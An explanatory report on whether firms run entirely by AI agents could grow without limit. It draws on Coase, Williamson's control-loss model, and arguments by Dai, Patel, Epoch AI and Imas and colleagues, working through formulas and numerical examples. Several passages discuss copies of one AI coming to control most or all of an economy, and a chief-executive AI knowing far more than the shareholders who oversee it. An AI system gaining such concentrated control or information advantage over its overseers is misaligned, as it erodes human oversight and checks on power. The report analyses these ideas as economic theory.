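# Whether Firms Staffed Entirely by AI Would Face Any Limit to Their Size

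## Why firms made of people stop growing

An AI-staffed firm is one in which AI agents do all the work and management, though people may still own it. An AI agent is software, built on a trained AI model, that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. An owner can run many copies of an agent at once, each a separate instance of the same model that starts with the same skills and dispositions. No AI-staffed firm exists today, but some writers expect that one could grow far beyond any present company, perhaps without limit, because it would escape the limits on companies staffed by people. Judging that claim requires knowing what those limits are, which economists have debated since at least the 1930s.

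Frank Knight, an American economist, gave the best-known statement of the question of why one firm does not produce everything. *What Can We Learn about Frank Knight’s Economic Theory from the Prefaces* (Emmett, 2021) recounts that in 1933 Lionel Robbins asked Knight to let him republish *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* for students at the London School of Economics, and to write a new preface. In that preface, Knight observed that a firm that controls a whole market can charge more than a firm with competitors, so the hope of monopoly gives every firm a reason for "continuous and unlimited expansion". He reasoned that something equally powerful must make firms less efficient as they grow, or competition could not last. He doubted that theory could explain much about it, since he thought the link between size and efficiency was largely a matter of personality and historical accident. Ronald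 Coase, a British economist, quoted the passage in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) and tried to supply the general answer that Knight had thought out of reach.

### Coase's rule

Coase defined the firm as the system of relationships that arises when an entrepreneur, rather than the price mechanism, directs resources. In a market, higher pay in another town leads welders to move there. Inside a company, a worker moves to another department because a manager orders it. The employment contract makes this possible. The employee agrees, in return for certain pay, to follow directions within limits, and the contract needs to state only those limits.

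People accept this arrangement because using a market involves transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them. Coase's Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), lists discovering prices, negotiating, drawing up contracts, making inspections and settling disputes. By employing a cook instead of hiring one afresh every evening, a restaurant pays most of these costs only once.

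Although direction saves money, Coase argued that some transactions stay on the market because direction has costs too, and these rise as the firm takes on more. In his account, a firm expands until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it. If *c(n)* is the cost of organising the *n*th transaction inside the firm and *m* is the cost of the same transaction on the market, then, leaving other firms aside, the firm grows while *c(n)* is below *m* and stops where the two are equal. The same logic applies to takeovers. Firm A absorbs the work of its supplier B only if organising that work costs A no more than it costs B plus the cost of the market transaction that the takeover saves.

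Coase gave three reasons why *c(n)* might rise. Each further transaction may cost more to organise than the last. The entrepreneur may make more mistakes, and fail to put people and machines where they are worth most. Some inputs may also cost a large firm more; Coase cited the common argument that able people would rather head a small business than a department of a big one. He expected the costs of organising and of mistakes to grow faster when a firm's transactions are far apart, differ in kind, or involve prices that are likely to change.

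Management costs explain why there are many firms only if those costs rise as a firm grows. Coase considered a world in which some transactions are always cheaper on the market and others always cheaper inside a firm, whatever the firm's size. Markets would survive in that world, but a single firm could run everything that the market did not. A new management technology that makes coordination cheaper enlarges firms, but it removes the limit on their size only if the cost stops rising as they grow.

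Cheaper coordination does not always enlarge firms. Coase expected the telephone and the telegraph to enlarge them by helping managers direct people at a distance. But he added in a footnote that the telephone also makes it easier to deal with outsiders, and that firms would shrink if it reduced the cost of using the market by more than the cost of organising.

### What favours size and what opposes it

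Coase's rule compares a firm with the market. Economists also compare large firms with small ones, asking how the cost of each unit changes as output grows. If it falls, the firm has economies of scale. Canbäck's survey of the literature, *Managerial Diseconomies of Scale* (1997), traces these to inputs that come only in large units, set-up costs and the division of labour. Fixed costs are the clearest example. A software company pays to write a program once, so the cost per customer falls as more customers buy it. Network effects also favour large firms, by increasing demand. A messaging service becomes more useful to each user as others join, so the largest service can attract new customers most easily.

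Diseconomies of scale are the opposite, costs per unit of output that rise as a firm grows. A simple formula shows how the two pull against each other. Let *q* be yearly output, *F* the fixed cost, *v* the cost of materials and labour for one unit, and *k* the amount by which each extra unit of output raises the coordination cost of every unit. The average cost is then

*AC(q) = F/q + v + kq*

The first term falls as the firm grows, and the last one rises. The average cost is lowest where they are equal, at *q = √(F/k)*. With a fixed cost of $100 million and a *k* of one cent, that size is 100,000 units a year. If better management cuts *k* a hundredfold, to a hundredth of a cent, the lowest-cost size rises tenfold, to one million units. The average cost keeps falling indefinitely only if *k* is zero. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has shown that real coordination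 costs follow a straight line, but anyone who believes in a limit to size has to assume some upward slope of this kind.

Canbäck describes a dispute in the early 1930s between two economists, Florence and E. A. G. Robinson, over whether there is a limit to how large a firm should grow. Florence held in 1933 that the best size for a firm was the largest possible one. He saw no theoretical limit to the gains from larger operations and thought a single leader could control an organisation of any size. He thought such firms did not exist because managers had not yet caught up with what they could do. In his 1931 book, which the blog post *The division of labour and the firm* (2016) summarises, Robinson had derived a separate best size from each of five factors (technique, management, finance, marketing and the risk of fluctuations) and treated a real firm as a compromise among them. In 1934 he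 singled out management, arguing that larger units need more coordination and that its cost rises until it outweighs the savings in production. He drew support from the first report on the sizes of British firms, which had just come out.

Later evidence does not fully support either man. According to Canbäck, unit costs tend to fall at first, then stay roughly level over a wide range of output, and rise only at very large sizes, if at all. That would explain why big and small firms coexist in the same industry. Concentration among the 117 largest American manufacturing firms was 45 per cent in 1931 and in 1960, and Canbäck found the same figure when he repeated the calculation for 1994. The largest firms should have gained share over those sixty years if size brought a steady advantage, and a growing economy should have split into more and more firms of the same size if each industry had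 one fixed best size. Instead, large manufacturers grew roughly in line with the manufacturing sector. The figures stop in the 1990s and leave out services and software, so they are weak evidence about companies whose main product costs almost nothing to copy.

### Incentive costs and information costs

Robinson's "coordination" covers two problems. In *Why Organizations Fail*, Garicano and Rayo (2016) argue that people in an organisation fail to act together because they do not want to, or because they do not know how to. Incentive costs are the coordination costs that exist because the members of a firm want different things. Information costs are those that would remain even if every member wanted the same thing.

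Garicano and Rayo illustrate an incentive cost with the manager of a powerful division who buys components that suit his own division, when standard parts would lower costs for the whole company. He may know what the company needs, but his own results matter more to him, and probably to whoever sets his bonus.

A chain of 500 bakeries would face information costs even if its staff cared only about the chain's profit. Suppose a shop assistant hears that the school across the road will hold a fair on Friday. She has to write this down, somebody at head office has to read her note along with those from the other 499 shops, and the order for extra bread has to go out before Friday. The chain loses sales if the note is unclear or the reader is busy. It could let each shop order its own bread, but it would then give up whatever it gained by ordering centrally.

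Many actual failures mix the two, but they can be separated by asking what problems would remain if all the members shared one aim. A shared aim would stop a subordinate from hiding a warning from the chief executive to protect himself, but it would not help if the warning sat unread among a thousand other messages. Much of the classic literature concerns one kind of problem or the other. Friedrich Hayek's argument that useful knowledge is scattered among many people, for example, concerns information, while Oliver Williamson's model of control loss, the share of a manager's intention that is lost at each layer of a hierarchy, can draw on both.

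Economists have refined the idea of coordination costs many times since Coase. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, list the main lines, and four of them recur in the debate about AI-staffed firms:

- **Transaction costs.** Williamson compared the cost of governing a deal by contract with the cost of governing it inside a firm, above all where one side has invested in equipment that is of little use with any other partner.
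- **Property rights.** Grossman and Hart argued that owning an asset means holding the residual control rights over it, the right to decide how it is used in situations that no contract foresaw, so that a merger strengthens one party's reasons to invest and weakens the other's.
- **Monitoring.** Alchian and Demsetz started from teams in which nobody can tell who contributed what, so that somebody has to watch the others and needs a claim on the profits as a reason to do it well.
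- **Agency.** Holmström and Milgrom studied the principal-agent problem, the loss that arises when someone acts for another but has different aims and better information, and showed that strong rewards for the work a boss can measure draw effort away from the work a boss cannot.

Hadfield and Koh classify the monitoring account under information costs, because the monitor lacks information about effort. This report treats monitoring as an incentive cost, because no one would need to monitor a team whose members all worked hard unasked. The other three accounts also depend heavily on parties with separate interests. Much of the modern theory of the firm is therefore about conflict among a firm's members, and is less informative about how large a firm could grow without that conflict. Robinson's problem of management does not depend on conflict, and neither does Coase's argument that an entrepreneur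 makes more mistakes as the business expands.

### Three meanings of "no limit"

The claim that a firm could grow without limit can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In the narrowest sense, a firm has no limit to its size if its internal costs never stop its growth, which means that *k* in the formula above is zero or too small to matter. Such a firm might still stay small. Its customers may want no more of the product, a regulator may block its mergers, or a rival with equally good management, and so no internal limit either, may hold half the market for decades.

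A stronger meaning is that the firm keeps outgrowing the rest of the economy, so that its share of total output rises every year. Its internal costs can rise too, as long as its advantages outweigh them. Suppose a firm produces 1 per cent of an economy's output and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the economy as a whole grows by 3 per cent. After a little over fifty years the firm produces 30 per cent, and from then on everybody else's output has to shrink for both growth rates to hold. Such a firm must eventually speed up the whole economy, displace other producers, or slow down.

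In the strongest sense, a firm with no limit to its size would run everything. This idea is older than the theory of the firm. Coase recalled that Lenin had promised to run the Russian economic system as one big factory, and that many Western economists called this impossible even though very large factories, each doing its own planning, operated around them. A firm that ran everything would have to organise each transaction more cheaply than the market or any independent firm could. It would also still have to deal with buyers. In a footnote to *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase remarks that the costs of retailing would disappear only if consumers lost their freedom to choose.

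### Measuring a firm whose staff are software

Claims about firm size also depend on how size is measured. More than 80 per cent of academic studies measure it by counting employees, according to a review that Canbäck cites. That measure fails for an AI-staffed firm, because the owner could start ten thousand copies of an AI in the morning and shut them down at night, and a copy that works twice as fast would still count as one.

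Revenue is easy to find, but it is a poor measure of how much a firm does itself. In 1994 the four largest companies in the world by revenue were Japanese trading houses, which bought and resold goods and manufactured almost nothing. Assets are a better measure, particularly for a firm that owns its data centres rather than renting them. Computing power is the nearest thing to a headcount, since it determines how many copies can run and how fast. As chips and models improve, however, the same computing power does more work, so a firm's output could grow while its computing power stayed the same. Value added, which is roughly revenue minus what the firm buys from others, is closest to what economists mean by size, but few firms publish it. Dividing it by the output of the whole economy gives the share that the two stronger meanings of "no limit" call for.

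Measuring a firm's size also requires deciding where the firm ends. Toyota directly employed 215,000 people in 2000, but Canbäck estimated that its sphere of influence, including suppliers and distributors, was probably more than a million. Drawing this boundary could be harder with AI, because a thousand legally separate companies might all rent copies of one model from one developer. Under Coase's definition, they remain separate firms as long as they act in response to prices rather than on the developer's orders.

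The largest companies staffed by people are small beside the world economy. Fortune (2026) ranks Amazon first by revenue, with more than $700 billion in 2025. World output is well over $100 trillion a year, so Amazon's revenue equals less than 1 per cent of it, and its value added is smaller still. The 500 largest companies together took in $43.1 trillion and employed 70.2 million people, or about 140,000 each on average. Fortune puts their combined revenue at more than a third of world output, although revenue counts many goods twice, once when a supplier sells a part and again when the buyer sells the finished product.

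## The argument that a firm of AI copies could grow without bound

Wei Dai, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), argued that AI could remove most of what keeps companies from growing much larger. Dai is a computer engineer, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do practically any work a person can do. His post is only a few paragraphs long, but other writers have since extended the argument. No one author sets out the whole of it. Put together from their writings, it has six premises:

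1. Size brings advantages. In many industries a larger firm has lower costs per unit or a more useful product.
2. Firms of people stop growing mainly because coordination costs rise with size until they outweigh those advantages.
3. Copies of one AI would all want the same thing, so a firm made of them would have almost no incentive costs.
4. Copies could pass on and pool what they know so cheaply that information costs would not hold the firm back either.
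5. The firm could keep deciding well what to produce, and notice its own mistakes, however large it became.
6. Nothing outside the firm would stop it, whether rivals, limited demand, scarce inputs or the law.

If the first five premises hold, a firm's internal costs never stop its growth. The claim that one firm would come to run most of an economy also depends on the sixth.

### Workers who all want the same thing

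Dai assumed that coordination costs rise faster than the number of people. He then imagined a company whose workers are all AGIs that are intent-aligned to the chief executive, meaning that each tries to do what the chief executive wants. Such a company would avoid nearly all incentive costs, including office politics, audits, employees' efforts to look good, and their withholding of information.

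He illustrated the problem of hidden information with a monopolist who would like to charge each buyer just under what the product is worth to them. If the monopolist asked buyers for that value, they would all name a low figure. So it sets one price for everybody and loses the customers for whom that price is too high. Copies of a single AI would have no such reason to mislead each other, so one copy could ask another and expect a truthful answer.

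Dai also expected a gain when monopolies in different industries merge, because they can then supply each other at cost. Suppose one company alone makes a battery, for $20, and another alone makes the torch that needs it. Daily sales of the torch are 100 minus its price in dollars, and the battery is its only cost. The battery maker earns most by charging $60, and the torch maker then earns most by charging $80. They sell 20 torches a day and make $1,200 between them. A merged company would count the battery at its cost of $20, charge $60 for the torch instead of $80, sell 40 a day and make $1,600. Companies of people can also merge to make this gain, but in Dai's account merging raises their coordination costs.

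A reader commented on the post that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made many of the same points in *Superintelligence* (2014). In discussing whether one AI project could pull ahead of its rivals, Bostrom wrote that bureaucracy and disloyal staff would presumably limit a project run by people, whereas an AI's parts "need not have individual preferences" that differ from those of the whole system. He claimed only that an AI might avoid some of the diseconomies of scale. Elsewhere in the book, in a list that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces, he described a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal. He suggested that a billion copies could synchronise their databases so that each knew whatever any of them had learned in the past hour, but only if they all stored knowledge in the same format.

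Dai had been working towards the argument for a decade. In *trade or merge?*, a 2008 mailing list message, he observed that two companies that want to cooperate can either trade, which involves bargaining and enforcement costs, or merge, which raises agency costs. He thought merging might be much more attractive to two AIs than it is to companies. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he suggested that AIs could merge by combining their utility functions, the numerical scores by which each ranks outcomes. The argument in the 2019 post doesn't need this step, because copies that all serve one person already share an aim. Dai noted a resemblance to Carl Shulman's earlier work on groups of emulated human brains, but expected groups of AGIs to grow larger.

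Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to the post that a shared aim would not remove the work of conveying information. In his experience of large companies, he agreed with their goals but could not easily understand their plans, which were very large and complex. Explaining such a plan in full might take a great deal of effort even if every worker were loyal.

Dai answered with an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. A merged company could run each division like a separate company, under a chief executive who steps in only on the rare occasions when coordinating them brings a gain. Economists call this selective intervention. If it works, a merger can never make things worse, because the merged company can always do whatever its parts did before. In the cost formula given earlier, unit costs would stay level instead of rising as the company added divisions.

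The answer has merit but is limited, because the gain from merging then depends on how often the chief executive can spot a worthwhile intervention without reading everything the divisions know. A company whose centre almost never intervenes has no internal limit to its size, but it also has little advantage over separate companies. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims are the larger problem. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had said that people with identical values can still coordinate badly, and Dai could not find out what other obstacles Hanson had in mind.

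Dai nevertheless drew the strongest conclusion of any of these writers. Looking only at efficiency, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not control everything, and he thought some states might act on this. He also cautioned that predictions based on theory, including his own, can be wrong, as when many intellectuals expected central planning to outperform markets.

### How Patel's firm would work

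Dai wrote little about how such a company would operate day to day. Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) gives much more detail. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, developed the essay with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. His main example is a future Google in which every worker and manager is an AI, including the chief executive, a post Sundar Pichai holds today.

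The argument starts with the fact that AI workers can be copied. Training the equivalent of a brilliant engineer may be expensive, but the firm does it once and then pays only for the computing power each copy uses. Google could run a million engineers as good as its best one. Because it could spread the training cost over all of them, it could also afford to give them deeper expertise than any person has time to acquire. The firm could also copy a whole team that has worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

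However, copying alone makes skilled labour cheap without favouring large firms over small ones. If a small rival can rent the same AI engineer by the hour, both firms' costs fall and neither gains an advantage.

Copying managers bears more directly on the limits to size. Pichai cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees and hundreds of products, so he works through middle managers. Patel counts 30,000 of them and would replace them all with copies of an AI chief executive, which could plan each product, review every change to the code and handle every negotiation. Orders would change little as they passed down, because the manager at each layer would have the same aims and judgement as the one above. But knowledge also has to pass up, and a copy that negotiates with a supplier learns things during the day that the other copies do not know.

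Patel's solution is merging, which means bringing what separate copies have learned back into one model or shared memory. A central AI, "mega-Sundar", would constantly send out specialised copies and reabsorb their experience. The copies could report in written summaries or exchange the internal numerical states in which a model represents information. An engineer might even insert a particular insight by editing the central model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Patel expects almost no miscommunication, and he expects the firm to preserve all of its copies' tacit knowledge, which they can use but cannot easily put into words.

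This is the boldest claim in the essay, and it is in tension with one of Patel's own footnotes. He wonders whether AIs should keep communicating in separate symbols, as they do when they write, because having to compress a thought turns it into an insight. A firm that communicated this way would deliberately discard some information, and would have to work out what it could do without.

The specialised copies would come from distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, usually a larger one. Patel thinks that they would differ mainly in their skills, which take up much of a model's capacity, and would share most of their factual knowledge, because facts take little space to store. A copy that ran a data centre could understand every component in it. However, specialisation makes the copies less uniform, and so harder to manage. The more a copy learns on its own, the more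 knowledge there is to bring back to the centre, and the less safely the centre can assume that the copy will judge a case as the centre would.

Patel would spend the most on decisions at the top. He suggests that Google might sensibly pay $100 billion a year for mega-Sundar's computation, so that it could, for example, simulate how competition regulators would respond to a takeover and then compare a thousand other strategies. Such a cost favours larger firms because it takes a smaller share of their revenue. $100 billion is 14 per cent of revenue for a company the size of Amazon, which takes in about $700 billion, but 1 per cent for a company that takes in $10 trillion. The advantage lasts only as long as more computation keeps improving the decisions.

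The last mechanism is copying whole units. Patel takes up a question from the independent writer Gwern Branwen about why excellent companies do not clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer was that companies consist of people, who cannot be copied. An AI-staffed firm could copy a successful division, give each copy some capital and a different industry to enter, and expand the ones that did well. Limited demand for any one product would then no longer hold back the firm's growth.

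The essay's tone is confident, but Patel warns at the start that he is only 25 per cent sure it roughly describes how such firms would work. He expects firms to become much larger than they are now, but he does not think it inevitable that one of them will take over the economy. Like Branwen, he thinks that internal planning needs correction from profits and losses in an outside market. He also expects one principal-agent problem to get worse, because shareholders would know no more than they do today while the chief executive would know almost everything.

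### Returns that grow with computing power

Low coordination costs allow a firm to grow, but the firm also needs something to gain from growing. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, describes one such gain. An AI developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its computers will hold. With more computing power, it can run more copies and train a better model, which improves every copy.

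Let *T* be the computing power spent on training and *I* the computing power spent on running copies. Epoch AI makes two assumptions. The first is that, for a given model, twice as much running power produces twice as much output. The second is that a developer can swap one kind of computing power for the other: if it divides *T* by some number *x*, it can keep output the same by multiplying *I* by *x* to the power *c*. Together these give

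*output ∝ I × Tᶜ*

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

Suppose two firms each have 100 units of computing power and use half to train a model and half to run copies of it. With *c* equal to 1, each produces 50 × 50 = 2,500 units of output, or 5,000 between them. If they merge and train one model together, they produce 100 × 100 = 10,000, twice as much from the same computers. With *c* equal to 0.5, the merger would raise their joint output by about 41 per cent.

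Epoch AI expects this to continue for some number of doublings and then stop. Developers can usually trade computing power used for training a model against computing power used for running it only over a range of a few orders of magnitude, and past some point, more training doesn't make a model meaningfully better at a given task. The calculation also leaves out falling prices.

The argument has two further weaknesses as an argument about the size of firms. First, it assumes that twice as many copies produce twice as much output, which means that copies never get in each other's way. Critics of premise 4 dispute this, and Epoch AI itself lists the assumption among the unrealistic features of its simple model. Second, firms need not merge to share a training bill. A thousand separate companies can rent the same model from one developer and pay for its training through their fees. The returns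 to scale then favour a very large developer, but its customers can stay small.

Data may tie the gains more closely to the firm that does the work. In their chapter for economists, Hadfield and Koh describe an "automation feedback loop", in which AI agents generate training data as they produce goods, and the data makes them better at producing. Human workers also learn from experience, but according to Hadfield and Koh, AI agents keep improving with amounts of data beyond what a person could learn from, and a firm can copy an improvement to all its agents. A firm whose marginal costs fall in this way tends to gain an advantage over smaller rivals.

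Patel has questioned how long such a loop would keep producing gains. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he reasoned that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand less, while the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed. He also did not expect that whichever developer first made progress on this kind of learning would pull far ahead, because competitors would soon copy the method. By August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he gave more weight to the advantage of being ahead, because a better model attracts more use and would then learn more from it. The two positions are compatible if the returns to data diminish slowly enough for an early lead to matter, but nobody has yet measured that rate.

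Hadfield and Koh also make the general case, writing that the obstacles keeping human firms from growing without bound "seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI". People communicate slowly and cannot put everything they know into words, whereas AI agents can transmit information almost instantly. Firms have to monitor people because most dislike work, but a developer could in principle design an AI's rewards so that it never shirks. Hadfield and Koh make the consequences for industry conditional on AI agents being able to coordinate and resolve conflicts of interest better than people, and elsewhere in the chapter they warn that developers cannot be sure what today's agents are trying to achieve.

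### How good coordination would have to be

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, turned that condition into a formal model. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Koh is also one of the two authors of the earlier chapter. They distinguish competence, which is how well agents do their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together. In their introductory example, a firm with *m* workers has

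*output per worker = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1)*

Here *L* is the competence of the team and *y* its average ability to coordinate. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in a small team and then levels off; they set *φ* at 1.75. The last factor combines the benefit of building on colleagues' work with the cost of spreading attention over more of them. When *y* is below 1, the cost is greater. Output per worker then peaks at

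*m\* = φ/(1−y) − 1*

The specialists in the example have a *y* of 0.75, which gives a best size of 6. Competence does not appear in this formula, so more brilliant workers who coordinate no better produce more at every size, but their firm stops growing at the same point. The best size depends on the gap between *y* and 1. If AI removed 99 per cent of that gap, the best size would rise from 6 to 699, which is still finite. At a *y* of exactly 1, output per worker has no peak, but the gains from growth keep shrinking. Above 1, output per worker rises without bound.

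Imas and colleagues chose the exact formula as an illustration and call the choice somewhat ad hoc. Still, the formula shows that even if AI removed almost all coordination costs, the small remaining friction would be enough to give the firm a best size, unless the centre could leave its divisions alone, as Dai proposed. Imas and colleagues present their results as scenarios, treat whether AI will ever pass the threshold as an empirical question, and consider current AI models fairly poor at coordinating.

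### What AI developers can already do

Copying is routine in 2026. Imas and colleagues mention deployments in which thousands of agents work in parallel on open mathematical problems. But a copy carries only what is in the model's weights and any notes it receives. Months of work change how an employee thinks, whereas current models mostly rely on written notes from one session to the next. Patel compares this to a series of students who have never touched a saxophone, each of whom reads the previous student's notes and then tries to play. Copying an experienced engineer with tacit knowledge intact would therefore require continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from its work after its initial training.

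Distillation is also in ordinary use, including the kind that combines several specialists. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on an AI model, describes how its developers trained seven specialist models and then taught their skills to a single general model. The general model wrote its own answers to practice problems. The specialist in each problem's field then calculated a probability for every word or word fragment in the answer, and training moved the general model's probabilities closer to the specialist's. This is a small working version of the cycle in which Patel's central AI sends out specialists and reabsorbs what they know.

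Merging specialists back into one model loses some of their gains. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) reports an experiment that averaged the weights of several specialists and then gave the resulting model fifty rounds of distillation. Together the two steps closed 92 per cent of the gap between the original model and the best specialists. Distillation closed 67 per cent of the gap that remained after averaging, which implies that averaging alone had closed about three-quarters of the original gap. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) adds that averaging works well while the models remain similar but is less reliable for large language models, and that distilling from new teachers can make a model lose some of what it already knew.

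A firm could do a great deal with 92 per cent recovery, but these experiments combined only a few specialists, which their developers had trained for the purpose, and measured the result on standard tests. Patel's firm would have to combine the daily experience of millions of copies, much of it relevant to only one customer or machine, and do so repeatedly without the losses accumulating. No published system does this, and lossless merging remains a conjecture.

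AI researchers disagree about how soon continual learning will be solved. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel wrote in December 2025 that learning at a human level might take another five to ten years. In August 2026 he still described continual learning as a future development. He added that combining many separately updated models into one may be harder than updating a single model, but he expects developers to solve that too.

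## Conflicts of interest inside a firm of copies

The gain to a firm from a staff of copies that all want the same thing depends on how much conflicts of interest hold back firms of people. Economists have found this surprisingly hard to establish. A common starting point is Oliver Williamson's 1967 model of control loss.

### What each layer loses

A manager can oversee only so many people, so a firm that takes on more workers needs more managers, and eventually managers to oversee the managers. Williamson assumed that each layer carries out only a fraction *a* of what the layer above intended. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, gives the simplest version of the model, in which a firm with *n* layers produces

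*output = (a × s)^(n−1)*

Each manager oversees *s* people. The owner is alone in the top layer, and the bottom layer has *s^(n−1)* production workers. An order passes down *n* − 1 steps to reach them, so only a fraction *a^(n−1)* of their work does what the owner intended.

Suppose every manager oversees 10 people, a fully effective worker produces output worth 1, and each member of the firm costs 0.5, whether manager or worker. If *a* is 0.9, a firm with six layers has 100,000 production workers, who do the work of 59,049 fully effective ones. The firm's 111,111 members cost 55,556, which leaves a profit of about 3,500. A seventh layer would multiply the cost by ten but the output by only nine, and the firm would lose about 24,000. Six layers is therefore the most profitable size.

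The result is extremely sensitive to *a*:

| Fraction carried out at each layer (*a*) | Most profitable number of layers | Members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 | 111,111 |
| 0.91 | 7 | 1,111,111 |
| 0.95 | 12 | about 111 billion |
| 0.99 | 59 | about 10⁵⁸ |
| 1 | no maximum | no maximum |

At 0.99, the production workers would be 58 layers below the owner. A limit would still exist in theory, but a firm would need more members than there are atoms in the Sun to reach it.

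Williamson's own version also lets pay rise with rank. If *w* is the cost of a production worker, *P* the price of a unit of output and *b* the ratio of pay at one layer to pay at the layer below, the best number of layers is

*n\* = 1 + [ln(w/P) + ln(s/(s − b)) + ln(ln s / ln(as))] / ln a*

With equal pay (*b* = 1), this gives 6.1 layers when *a* is 0.9 and 59.05 when *a* is 0.99, which agrees with the table once the firm has to choose a whole number of layers. If pay rises by half with each step up, the best size when *a* is 0.9 drops from six layers to five. Unless the firm spends far more on decisions at the top, as Patel proposes, equal pay is a reasonable assumption for copies, because a copy uses the same computing power per hour in any post.

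These results differ from those of Imas and colleagues, whose formula still gave a best size in the hundreds for a team with almost no friction. In Williamson's model, each extra layer the firm can sustain multiplies its size by ten, so even a modest reduction in losses makes the firm far larger. Whether nearly eliminating friction would effectively remove the limit on size therefore depends on how losses build up. Neither formula is based on measurements of AI agents.

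Williamson's model also makes strong assumptions. The price is fixed, so a firm with 111 billion members sells everything it makes at the same unit price as a firm with eleven. Every layer loses the same fraction, independently of the others, and nothing later makes up for the loss. Copies would probably not fit this pattern. If they all misread an order in the same way, for example, the loss might occur once instead of at every layer, but probably no layer would notice it.

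The model also does not specify what causes the losses. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed on a story or a drawing one after another. In one, a drawing of an owl became a cat after eighteen people had redrawn it. Mookherjee notes that everyone in such a chain may believe they have passed on the important points. Williamson thought that orders would be distorted in this way even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' aims, and that conflicting aims would increase the losses.

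Copies with a shared aim would therefore raise *a*, but not to 1. If conflicts of interest caused half of a 10 per cent loss, removing them would raise *a* from 0.9 to 0.95, and the firm's best size would grow from about a hundred thousand members to more than a hundred billion. Software could also reduce the other half of the loss, because every layer can read the original order instead of a retelling. Reports from below are harder to pass on whole because there are too many for one reader.

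### Whether conflicts limit size at all

Economists have struggled to model the intuitive idea that lazy or self-interested staff limit a firm's size. Mookherjee describes a 1978 attempt by Calvo and Wellisz, in which all employees would rather work less. Supervisors check on them at random, and an employee caught shirking loses pay for the missing time. Supervisors shirk as well, so they need supervisors of their own.

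Suppose an owner can watch ten workers. Each works nine-tenths of the time, produces 0.9 and costs 0.5 in wages. Her profit is 4, more than the 1 she could make by doing the work herself. To expand, she turns the ten workers into supervisors. Because they also work only nine-tenths of the time, each can watch nine people as closely as she watched ten. The firm now has 90 workers who produce 81, and 100 employees who cost 50, so her profit rises to 31. One more layer raises it to 274, and it keeps growing without limit with each added layer.

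Unlike in Williamson's model, the tenth of the time lost to shirking reduces output only once, at the bottom of the hierarchy. A supervisor's shirking matters only because it reduces the number of people that supervisor can watch. Later models reach the same result under more realistic assumptions about supervision. The firm's size is limited again if employees know in advance when someone will check on them, because they then work only while someone is watching, and the owner's time for supervising runs out. In 1994 Qian restored the limit by assuming that every supervisor's effort multiplies the firm's output directly. Mookherjee objects that this assumption brings back Williamson's compounding losses without explaining them.

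If Calvo and Wellisz are right, shirking makes human-staffed firms less profitable but does not stop their growth. Replacing the staff with AI copies that do not shirk would then raise profits at every size but would not change the limit on the firms' size. Dai's argument depends on a kind of conflict that does more harm as the firm grows.

### Why a merged firm cannot leave its parts alone

Williamson offered a candidate in his account of selective intervention, the arrangement on which Dai's answer to Shah relies. Suppose a bakery chain buys the mill that supplies its flour and means to overrule the mill's manager only when this brings a gain. If that worked, every further merger would pay too, until one firm ran everything. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, his Nobel lecture, argued that the plan fails because it depends on four promises that neither side has enough reason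 to keep:

- The chain lets the mill keep its profits, after charges such as overheads and depreciation, so that the manager has as much reason to work hard as she did when the mill was independent.
- The manager takes proper care of machines that the chain now owns.
- The chain intervenes only when it expects a net gain.
- The chain reports the gains honestly and shares them as agreed.

The chain keeps the accounts, so it can charge the mill more for overheads or set a low internal price for flour. Neglect of the machines is discovered late and is hard to prove. The chain can also falsely claim that circumstances justified an intervention. Williamson added that larger firms leave more room for office politics. *Another Cost of Selective Intervention* (Klein, 2006) describes how managers who expect this do not believe the promise of independence and protect their own returns in ways that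 reduce the firm's value.

Suppose the mill's manager and the head of the chain are copies of one AI, and both care only about the firm's total profit. They would not need to agree on who keeps the mill's earnings, because neither would care which division had the money. The manager would maintain the machines because the firm needs them, and could believe the head's promise not to interfere without good reason. Each of Williamson's four promises would either hold or no longer matter.

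The head could still intervene by mistake. One explanation for why large firms are so centralised, from the economics website Econlib (2009), is that chief executives tend to overestimate how much better they can do than a decentralised organisation. A shared aim would not correct this error of judgement, so an AI chief executive would have to recognise when the copy at the mill knew more about milling than it did.

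Crémer's *Solving the "Selective Intervention" Puzzle* (2010) compares the explanations economists have given since Williamson posed the problem. In all of them, the owner keeps making decisions after agreeing to the contract and cannot commit to leaving the merged unit alone. Milgrom and Roberts, for example, pointed out that staff spend time lobbying anyone who can overrule a decision. A firm could tell its managers to ignore the lobbying, but some of it contains useful information that managers will want to act on once they have heard it.

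According to Crémer, even a benevolent owner can weaken a manager's incentive to work hard. In a model he published in 1995, a manager works hard partly to show that she is able, because good results are a sign of both effort and talent. An owner who can observe her talent directly will recognise it even after a bad year, so the manager has less reason to work hard than she would for an owner who knew less about her.

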